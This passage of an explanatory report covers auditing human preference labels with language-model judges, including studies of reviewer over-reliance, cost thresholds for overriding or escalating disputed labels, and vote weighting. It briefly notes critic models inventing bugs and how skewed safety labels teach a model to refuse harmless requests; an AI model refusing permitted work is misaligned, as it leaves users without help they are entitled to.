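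Some of these gains may have come directly from the human checks. If GPT-5.4 was wrong on 36% of the 101 checked pairs, correcting those errors would add about 1.2 of the 3.3 points, provided that the accuracy figure includes the checked pairs. Which pairs were checked mattered less. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, accuracy rose by 3.3 points when the method's own rule selected the pairs and by 2.8 points when they were selected at random.

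Like "Trust or Escalate", *AURA* treats the human choice as correct, so it can learn to reverse the judge's verdict even when the judge has found a real labelling error. As with a probe, a company would need to base *AURA* on checks by careful reviewers instead.

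## What happens when a disputed label goes back to a person?

A person who reviews a disputed label can also be wrong. In the first invented audit, the judge objected to 85 wrong labels and 135 correct ones. A reviewer who is right on 90% of those 220 pairs would correct about 77 errors and introduce about 14, leaving 37 wrong labels in the dataset instead of 100. A reviewer who is right on 60% would correct 51 errors and introduce 54, leaving 103. In this example, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is right more than about 61% of the time, and disputed pairs are often the hardest in the dataset.

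Reviewers can decide differently depending on what they see. Over-reliance means that, on items the AI gets wrong, people do worse with its help than they would alone. Under-reliance means they still answer wrongly when the AI has the right answer. Anchoring is a pull towards the first answer a person sees, especially a plausible one. It can also affect questions of taste, changing the label without making it more or less correct.

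### Ten conditions on hard sentences

Jain and colleagues tested how to help people with the sentences on which their fact-checking AI had low confidence. They ran ten versions of the task, each with about 72 people who took part in no other version. One group worked without AI help. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

- Search results: the AI's queries and the pages they returned.
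- Evidence: quotations the AI had selected from those pages.
- Reasoning: a short explanation of whether each claim in the sentence was true.
- Judgments: the AI's verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.
- Confidence: a percentage for how likely the verdict was to be right.

In an illustrative case about vitamin C in strawberries, the AI's evidence included a food database entry giving 58.8 mg per 100 grams. The AI compared this with the 40 mg an adult needs each day and judged the sentence "accurate". In the "debate" condition, one of the nine groups saw two such outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The researchers warned all nine groups that the AI could be wrong.

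The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The AI itself was right on 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied by the other figures) |

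Showing raters evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgments helped more when the AI was right, but made their ratings much worse when it was wrong. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its judgment and confidence without evidence. When they saw only the overall judgment, the harm was not statistically significant.

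Neither search results alone nor the debate clearly changed raters' accuracy, perhaps because raters ignored them. Raters who saw the debate were right 64.9% of the time. The debate was a weak test of showing both sides, because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both and the text was twice as long as in any other condition. Jain and colleagues note that earlier studies found debate useful when the AI knew something the person didn't.

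The harm is better supported than the benefit. The over-reliance on reasoning and judgments had a p-value below 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The overall improvement from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which would not pass a standard correction for comparing nine kinds of help with the unassisted group.

Over-reliance would do more damage in an audit where most objections are wrong. The next table applies these accuracy rates to the 220 objections in the invented audit. The table is only an illustration, since the rates come from fact-checking rather than choosing between two answers.

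| What the reviewer sees | Errors corrected (of 85) | Correct labels spoiled (of 135) | Wrong labels in the dataset afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 61 | 52 | 91 |
| Search results and evidence | 67 | 49 | 82 |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgments | 73 | 74 | 101 |

With the judge's reasoning and judgments in view, reviewers would correct the most errors but leave the dataset slightly worse than before the audit.

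### Practice reduced the benefit

To take a majority vote, Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and evidence. The majority vote of the 264 participants was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. With the AI deciding the other sentences, the combined system was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when unassisted people decided the low-confidence ones.

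Practice may explain part of that gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again and this round had no unassisted group for comparison. In a later round with practised raters, the combined system reached 90.3% when people had no help and 90.5% when they had evidence, so evidence no longer made a meaningful difference.

Showing practised raters everything, including the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% without help to 70.0%. These raters had become considerably more accurate than the AI on such sentences, so following its verdict was now less likely to correct a mistake and more likely to cause one. A company that tests a review screen on new staff therefore needs to test it again once they have experience.

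### Critiques as objections

OpenAI had earlier tried to help raters by showing them a model's criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred these critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", an early example of auditing human ratings with a language model.

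The critics sometimes invented bugs, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer invented ones. If the same holds for preference labels, a human reviewer would help mainly by rejecting false flags, which is valuable when most objections are wrong.

According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed code with help from a model called CriticGPT did better than those without it 60% of the time. OpenAI said it was starting to bring similar models into its labelling process.

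### When annotators see a suggested label

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested anchoring on a task with few clear right answers. They recruited 410 people to label quotations from community conversations, such as discussions in New York about COVID-19 vaccines. Five people read each quotation and chose the themes that applied. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

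Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed for the New York quotations. When annotators saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were displayed. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

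The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Unassisted majorities identified only 4 of 200 quotations as showing someone basing a vaccine decision on data, while majorities who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text identified 19. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, GPT-4's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, even though GPT-4's own labels had not changed.

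The study had no independent standard of correctness, so the increase in agreement doesn't show whether the assisted labels were better or worse. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions, although they did no better on questions that checked their understanding. They also took longer, partly because they had to rate the suggestions.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, which let them control the errors. They varied whether people had to enter the correct figure when they rejected one, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants could earn a bonus.

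Having to enter the right figure made people reject fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent. Neither the quality of the first three figures nor the bonus had a clear effect.

A review form can create the same problem if it requires an explanation only from people who reverse a label. Reviewers may then keep more labels to save effort. The company can avoid this by requiring the same amount of work for every answer.

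Beck and colleagues also found that people who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants completed the attitude survey. Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one.

### Who should decide?

| Reviewer | Best placed to settle | Main weakness |
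|---|---|---|
| Original rater | Whether the label was a slip | May defend the earlier choice |
| Fresh rater | Whether someone else would choose the same answer | Adds only one fallible opinion |
| Several raters | Whether people share a preference | Costs more, and shared mistakes remain |
| Senior reviewer | What the guideline requires | One person's interpretation becomes the rule |
| Domain expert | Whether a specialised claim is correct | Has no special authority on matters of taste |

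Asking the original rater "Why did you choose this answer?" is a poor test, since Wu's participants readily justified choices they hadn't made. The company could instead show the pair again among ordinary work, without mentioning the dispute. If the rater chooses differently the second time, the first choice could have been a slip, or the rater may never have had a firm preference, so a third opinion would help.

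Jain and colleagues found that majority votes were more accurate than individual raters. In their first experiment, individual raters were right on 75.1% of all the sentences and majority votes on 80.6%. In the later round with evidence, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences and majority votes on 84.5%. But if all the reviewers see the same suggestion, as in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, they may make the same mistake, which would make their agreement misleading.

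Some errors require knowledge that additional ordinary raters can't supply. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A majority vote would usually accept a rule-based error, whereas one person who knew the rules could fix it.

A senior reviewer can also change what counts as an error. When Duolingo had sentences relabelled for what they imply about the speaker, Gao and colleagues found almost no agreement between the old and new gender labels in English and Chinese, with kappas below 0.1, but kappas above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian. Annotators had differed over whether a mention of a partner showed the speaker's gender, and the revised guideline ruled out that inference. Many of the changed labels may therefore reflect a new rule rather than the original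 annotators' carelessness.

A similar problem affects the reviews in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, where two adjudicators used their own definitions of an invented fact. Their rulings could differ from the original labels because the definitions differed. To find label errors, a company needs to give reviewers the guideline that the raters used.

Whoever decides, the company needs to know how often two such reviewers would agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no figures for agreement between raters. The company could measure agreement by having two people independently judge the same sample of disputed pairs.

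### Keeping the second decision independent

A preference pair has only two answers, so a reviewer who sees the label and knows that it is disputed also knows the judge's verdict. To get an independent decision, the company has to hide the label as well as the objection. Li and colleagues hid both in their review of disputed benchmark items.

A reviewer can still see useful facts when the verdict is hidden. In the earlier example of two Python functions, these could include the raters' guideline and the results of running both programs. The reviewer could learn from the test results whether either function failed, without being told which answer to choose. But if the guideline asks for comments that a beginner can follow, an objection such as "the shorter solution is better" could distract the reviewer from that rule.

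Even evidence can mislead if the judge selects it, because a judge that favours one answer may quote only the sources that support it. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the raters could see the search results as well as the selected quotations, and could do their own research online.

A company can also show reviewers the model's output only after they have made an initial judgment, as Duolingo does. Gao and colleagues did not measure how well this prevents anchoring, but Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring people to decide before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance on it.

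Having reviewers decide before they see the judge's objection also lets the company save both decisions and count how often reviewers change their minds. On pairs with known answers, it can check whether they switched to the right answer or away from it. Without the initial decision, the company would struggle to tell whether the judge's argument had convinced a reviewer or the reviewer had already agreed with it.

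In KALEIDOSCOPE, the evaluation tool for public agencies in Singapore, reviewers must choose a label from the rubric instead of clicking to approve or reject the judge's label. Tan and colleagues intended this to discourage reviewers from approving it automatically, but their small pilot didn't test whether it worked.

Selecting a label takes more effort than clicking "approve", but requiring reviewers to do so may not be enough, because they can still see the judge's suggestion and copy it. In one condition tested by Schroeder and colleagues, people saw suggestions as text and had to select every label themselves, yet they still adopted most of the suggestions.

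### Penalising raters for objections

A company might use objections to measure raters' performance, for example by cutting the pay of people whose labels the judge often disputes. Some of those people will be careless, but a careful rater can also avoid objections by learning which answers the judge prefers and choosing those.

Suppose a rater prefers a concise answer but knows that the judge usually picks the longer one. If the judge's objections cost the rater money, choosing the longer answer is safer. The label then reflects the rater's guess about the judge instead of the rater's own preference.

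Suppose the rater and the judge are each right on 85% of pairs and make independent mistakes. They agree on 74.5% of pairs, and 97% of the labels they agree on are right. If the rater learns to imitate the judge perfectly, they agree on every pair but are right on only 85%. The higher agreement is no evidence that the labels are correct, as is also the case when raters copy a language model's answers. The audit also no longer flags any labels for a reviewer to check.

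This argument rests on incentives, not on an experimental result. The study by Schroeder and colleagues supports it indirectly, since it found that people's labels can move towards a model's without any independent evidence that the labels have improved. But their annotators faced no penalty for disagreeing with the model. Imitation would also be harder for raters who never see the judge's verdicts and can't work out its preferences from the pattern of penalties.

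Paying for accuracy is safer in principle, but it may not improve the work. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being right at least 80% of the time. The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and people who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still relied too heavily on the AI.

A company can check raters whose labels the judge often disputes, then evaluate them by the results of a blind review. It also needs to review some labels that the judge accepted. Otherwise, a rater could avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the judge, even when both were wrong.

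## When should an objection override the label, be escalated or be ignored?

A company can ignore an objection, override the label, escalate the dispute or drop the pair. It should choose the option with the least expected harm, given how likely the label is to be wrong and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Comparing the four costs

Let p be the probability that the flagged label is wrong. The harm from one wrong label counts as 1, and the other losses are in the same unit. The table assumes that one of the two answers is better.

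| Response | Expected cost | What the company pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | p | Keeping a label that was wrong |
| Override | 1 − p | Spoiling a label that was right |
| Escalate | h + r | The review fee, h, plus the chance that the reviewers decide wrongly, r |
| Drop | d | Losing what the pair would have taught the model |

With h = 0.15, r = 0.10 and d = 0.30, escalating has a loss of 0.25, which is always lower than the loss from dropping. The company should ignore objections when p is below 25% and override labels when p is above 75%, because the loss from each is then below 0.25. It should escalate the disputes in between.

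If the review fee rises to 0.30, escalating costs 0.40 and dropping the pair becomes cheaper. The company should then ignore objections that are less than 30% likely to be right, override the label when the objection is more than 70% likely to be right, and drop the pairs in between. In general, the thresholds are m and 1 − m, where m is the smaller of h + r and d. If m is more than 0.5, the company should accept whichever verdict is more likely to be right, without escalating or dropping any pairs.

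These costs are hard to measure, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that companies usually don't know such costs. If a review costs 70 cents, a fee of h = 0.15 implies that avoiding one wrong label is worth about $4.70. The cost of dropping a pair, d, may also be lower than 0.30, since removing disputed pairs usually worked better than flipping them in PrefCleanBench. If d were 0.10, the company should drop every disputed pair with p between 10% and 90%.

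Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, estimated these costs for content moderation. They calculated the cost of a review from the reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers it would drive away. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. Under the rule above, a review would never be worthwhile at that cost, because accepting the more probable verdict costs, on average, at most 0.5 times as much as an error. Their formula makes reviews look more attractive because it counts a cost for every error that gets through and also a benefit for every error that a review catches.

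### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The expected-cost rule adapts the reject option, which lets a classifier return no answer when the risk of error is too high. Chow (1957) designed a character-recognition system by assigning costs to errors, rejections and correct answers.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the usual form of Chow's rule for two classes. If the penalty for rejecting an item is c, the classifier answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" when it is below c, and otherwise rejects the item. In an audit, "yes" would mean that the label is wrong, and rejecting would mean dropping the pair. Setting c to 0.30 gives the thresholds of 30% and 70%.

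The classifier's decision depends only on which side of each threshold the probability falls. Similarly, an auditor doesn't need to distinguish a p of 85% from one of 95%, because the company would override the label in either case.

In research on learning to defer, a model that rejects a case passes it to an expert who can also be wrong, instead of incurring a fixed penalty. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows the penalty for deferring to include the expert's errors and a fee for asking, which corresponds to h + r. Without a fee, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

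The value of r can vary greatly between types of pair. When Jain and colleagues gave people the sentences on which their AI had low confidence, the majority vote of unassisted raters was wrong about 29% of the time. With r = 0.29 and a review fee of 0.15, escalation would cost 0.44, so a company that could drop the pair for 0.30 should do that instead.

### When neither answer is better

In some disputed pairs, neither answer is better, so the label and the judge's verdict are both wrong. In the blind review by Li and colleagues, for example, 5 of the 14 RewardBench labels that both judges disputed remained undecided.

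In an invented sample of 100 objections, reviewers find 62 wrong labels, 8 correct labels, and 30 pairs in which neither answer is better. The table uses the original costs and assumes that naming a winner when neither answer is better does half as much harm as a wrong label, and that dropping such a pair does none.

| Response | 62 wrong labels | 8 correct labels | 30 pairs with no better answer | Total cost |
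|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 62 | 0 | 15 | 77 |
| Override | 0 | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Escalate | 15.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Drop | 18.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 21 |

Dropping a label takes the least effort. If the reviewers had been forced to pick a winner and had chosen at random on the 30 tied pairs, they would have judged about 77 of the 100 labels wrong. The company would then have estimated p at 77% and overridden all the labels. Reviewers therefore need the option to answer "neither is better". *AURA* excludes ties, so it can't identify these pairs.

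Once a reviewer has confirmed that two answers are equally good, the company can record a tie if its training method accepts one. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a tie trains the reward model to score the answers equally. A disagreement between the judge and the rater isn't enough reason to record a tie, because one of them may be wrong. If both answers are harmful or false, dropping the pair is usually better.

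### Estimating p for each group

A single estimate of p for all objections would hide large differences between them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when the estimated probabilities are wrong. An auditor can get better estimates by grouping the objections and having people rule blind on a random sample from each group.

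Four questions are useful for sorting them, since each concerns a known weakness of judges:

- Does the judge give the same verdict when the auditor swaps the answers?
- Did the human choose the shorter answer?
- Did a model from the judge's family write the answer the judge prefers?
- Does the dispute concern a fact that someone can check, or a matter of taste?

The answers to these questions divide objections into 16 possible groups. Reviewing 100 objections from each would take 1,600 rulings, so a company may need to combine groups or fit a statistical model that estimates the effect of each answer. It should choose the groups before seeing the rulings. Otherwise, it may pick a group that looks reliable only by chance.

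In an invented audit, 2,000 objections fall into three groups, and reviewers rule on 100 from each.

| Group | Objections | Labels found wrong (of 100) | Plausible range for p | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact, same verdict after a swap | 600 | 86 | 78–91% | Override |
| Checkable fact, verdict changes after a swap | 400 | 48 | 38–58% | Escalate |
| No checkable fact, human chose the shorter answer | 1,000 | 14 | 9–22% | Ignore |

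Across all 2,000 objections, p averages about 42%, so a company that knew only this average would escalate them all, at a total cost of 500. Choosing a response for each group requires far fewer reviews and costs 324: 84 for overriding, 100 for escalating and 140 for ignoring. The sample would add at most 45 in review fees.

The choices in this example don't require precise costs. With the estimated values of p, they stay the same as long as escalating costs between 0.14 and 0.48 and dropping costs more than escalating.

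A smaller sample could make the choice less certain. If reviewers had ruled on only 25 objections in the first group and found 22 labels wrong, p could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%, a range that includes the 75% threshold. But a mistake near a threshold does little harm. If p were really 70%, overriding would have an expected loss of 0.30 per pair, compared with 0.25 for escalating.

The estimates apply only to objections like those in the sample. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting an item because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is unlike the training data. An audit needs the same distinction. If the sample contained only English conversations, the company has no reliable value of p for objections to labels on Thai conversations and should escalate them until it has reviewed a sample in Thai.

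Bachar and colleagues also separate doubts caused by missing evidence from those caused by gaps in the written policy. Their system sends the first kind to senior reviewers and uses the second to update the policy or retrain the model. In an audit, a gap in the guideline could affect hundreds of labels, so asking reviewers to settle each label separately would waste money and might produce inconsistent decisions.

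### When some mistakes cost more

The rule so far treats all wrong labels as equally bad. If errors in one kind of label are ten times as bad but a review costs the same, the thresholds move from 25% and 75% to 11.5% and 88.5%, so the company escalates more disputes.

For safety-relevant labels, the harm from a wrong label may also depend on which way it is wrong. Suppose training a model to prefer a dangerous answer does ten times as much harm as training it to refuse a harmless request. The table keeps the original review fee and reviewer error rate, but leaves out the option of dropping an example because the company has too few to spare.

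| Disputed choice | Ignore the objection | Escalate | Override the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater chose the refusal, judge prefers the riskier answer | p below 61% | 61–97% | p above 97% |
| Rater chose the riskier answer, judge prefers the refusal | p below 3% | 3–39% | p above 39% |

The company would override the rater's choice of a riskier answer even when that choice was probably right. If it exaggerated the danger, these overrides would teach its model to refuse too many harmless requests.

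A company that wants to know how opinion divides should ignore the judge's objections to minority preferences, because overriding or dropping those labels distorts accurate data. Suppose 100 people compare similar pairs, with 80 preferring formal answers and 20 preferring casual ones, and the judge objects to half of the casual choices. Overriding those ten labels raises the share of formal choices from 80% to 90%, and dropping them raises it to 89%.

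Errors in a test set affect how the company compares models. Overriding every disputed label, or dropping every disputed pair, would leave only labels that match the judge's verdicts. The judge would then score 100%, and models with similar preferences would gain an unfair advantage. Escalation is therefore usually worth more for a test set than for training data, especially if the company will use the set repeatedly.

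Corrected test scores also need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues replaced labels only on items that people had reviewed and reached a decision on. They present the resulting accuracy as a check on how much label errors matter, not as a new score.

A company that assesses raters by counting objections to their labels risks punishing careful raters. Suppose a judge flags 85% of wrong labels and 15% of correct ones. In 200 labels, a rater who is wrong 5% of the time would receive about 37 objections, and one who is wrong 10% of the time would receive about 44. Chance typically moves each count by about five, so the company often couldn't tell from the totals which rater makes twice as many mistakes.

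### Should a judge ever override a matter of taste?

The argument against overriding a label is that the rater's preference is the information the company wanted. If someone prefers a dry joke to a silly one, the judge's objection is not evidence that the person chose wrongly. Overriding many such labels would also mean presenting the judge's preferences as human preference data.

Estimating p doesn't solve this problem, because a fresh reviewer and the original rater may have different tastes. If 80% of people prefer the silly joke, fresh reviewers would reject about 80% of the labels that favour the dry one. The company would estimate p at about 80%, above the 75% threshold, and override the labels even though every one was accurate.

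Defenders of overriding can reply that people sometimes misrecord their own tastes. A rater who likes dry humour may still click the wrong answer, and keeping that label doesn't respect the rater's preference. Many disputes about taste are also about the guideline. If a company asks for short answers, a rater who chooses a long one because it is charming has mislabelled the pair.

The reply is convincing when the guideline settles the choice, but a judge's disagreement is poor evidence that the rater made a mistake on a matter of taste. Showing the same rater the pair again is a better test. The company should keep the label if the rater repeats the choice. If the rater reverses it, repeating the test further or recording a tie would be safer than automatically overriding the label.

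### Keeping both votes

A company doesn't have to choose between the human label and the judge's verdict. It can keep both and use them to estimate the probability that each answer is better. Suppose the rater is right 85% of the time, the judge is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the rater chooses A and the judge chooses B, and either answer was equally likely to be better beforehand:

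P(A is better) = (0.85 × 0.20) / (0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80) = 59%

If both choose A, the probability is about 96%. A reward model can train on these probabilities instead of treating both labels as certain.

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) notes that weighting votes by reliability has a long history, citing work by Dawid and Skene from 1979. Their method estimates the correct answers and the voters' error rates together:

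1. It starts with a rough estimate of each correct answer, such as the majority vote.
2. It uses those estimates to work out how often each voter makes each kind of error.
3. It recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to reliable voters.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

With only one human vote and one judge's verdict per pair, this method can't show whether the human or the judge is more accurate, because their agreement rate would be the same if their accuracies were swapped. To find out, the company would need more voters or a set of carefully adjudicated labels.

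Shared errors are another weakness. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* warns that different prompts or models may in effect be copies of one another. If a second judge copied the first in the example, treating the two as independent would change the result from a 59% chance that A is better to a 74% chance that B is better, without any new evidence. The basic method also assumes that each item has one correct answer, so it can treat people with minority tastes as unreliable voters.

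Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, avoids that assumption by estimating how a group of people would divide. The judge predicts the division, and the method treats its prediction as equivalent to a certain number of human labels:

estimated share choosing A = (λ × judge's prediction + human votes for A) / (λ + number of human votes)

Here λ is the weight of the judge's prediction. If the judge predicts that 40% of people would choose A, three of four raters choose A, and λ is 5, the estimate is (5 × 0.4 + 3) / (5 + 4), or about 56%.

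This also helps show where another human label would be useful. One more vote adds almost no information when 100 people have split 50–50, but it adds much more when only two people have voted and they disagree. The estimated share is 50% in both cases, so an auditor who escalated the pairs closest to 50% couldn't tell them apart.

Lail tested the idea on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The method used GPT-5.6 Terra's prediction of how people's answers would divide, along with 0 to 10 human labels per pair. Lail then compared ways to select 10% of the pairs for further labels. Selecting pairs where the method lacked information removed 15.0 units of error, while selecting those with the greatest overall uncertainty removed 8.2.

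A much simpler rule, choosing the items with the fewest labels, removed 14.3 units, so the experiment doesn't show that the more complicated method is worthwhile. That method's advantage over ranking by overall uncertainty also nearly disappears when every item has the same amount of evidence. A company with one label per pair may therefore gain little from the method, unless it can identify pairs on which the judge's predictions are less reliable.

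Weighted votes are useful in training, but some decisions require a single answer. In a performance review, for example, a company has to decide whether or not to count a rater's label as a mistake.

### Recording the reasons for a label

A preference label shows which answer won, but not why. If the company also records the steps that led to the label, a reviewer can see where the judge disagrees. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* tests a system that works in three steps:

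1. A language model records facts about the prompt and answers, such as whether the topic is sensitive, whether the user wants instructions, and whether an answer refuses.
2. Eight written rules turn those facts into one of five verdicts for each answer, such as "helpful compliance" or "unjustified refusal".
3. A fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which answer wins.

In one case, a user asked for examples of boring and entertaining advertisements for lawyers. One answer discussed them and the other refused. The system recorded the topic as harmless, classified the refusal as unjustified, and ranked the first answer higher. A reviewer who disagreed could challenge the description of the topic, the rule about refusals, or the ranking.

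A reviewer can correct a disputed label if the model recorded a fact incorrectly, but if a rule is wrong, the company needs to change the rule and recalculate every label that depends on it. For example, one rule counts any informative answer to a request for instructions on a sensitive topic as harmful, even if the answer offers a safe alternative. Sending each resulting objection to a different reviewer would treat one faulty rule as many separate label errors.

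The system also leaves some pairs unlabeled. Of the study's 481 pairs, 11 had answers with equally ranked verdicts, and another five included an answer that no rule covered. The remaining 465 received labels. When the same language model judged the answers directly, it ranked them equally in 22 of those pairs and reversed 93 of the other 443 labels. These reversals don't show which labels were right, because the study didn't have people decide the disputes.

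A clear record can still contain mistakes. The model and human raters both judged whether users wanted step-by-step instructions. On 182 prompts where the model gave a usable answer and the raters had a clear most common answer, the two differed 43 times. In every case, the model's answer was yes when the raters' was no. The study didn't test whether the records help people find errors or make better decisions.

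The labels in this study came from a model and written rules, so applying the approach to human preferences would require a different record. A rater could select the part of the guideline that decided their choice and mark the relevant passage in each answer. In the earlier example of two Python functions, the rater might select "a beginner can follow the comments". If the judge objected that the other function was shorter, the reviewer would see that the dispute was about the criteria, not whether the code worked.

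Raters would need to record these details while both answers were still on the screen. Even then, a recorded reason wouldn't prove that the label is right, because Wu's participants gave plausible reasons for choices they hadn't made, but it can help a reviewer find the point in dispute.
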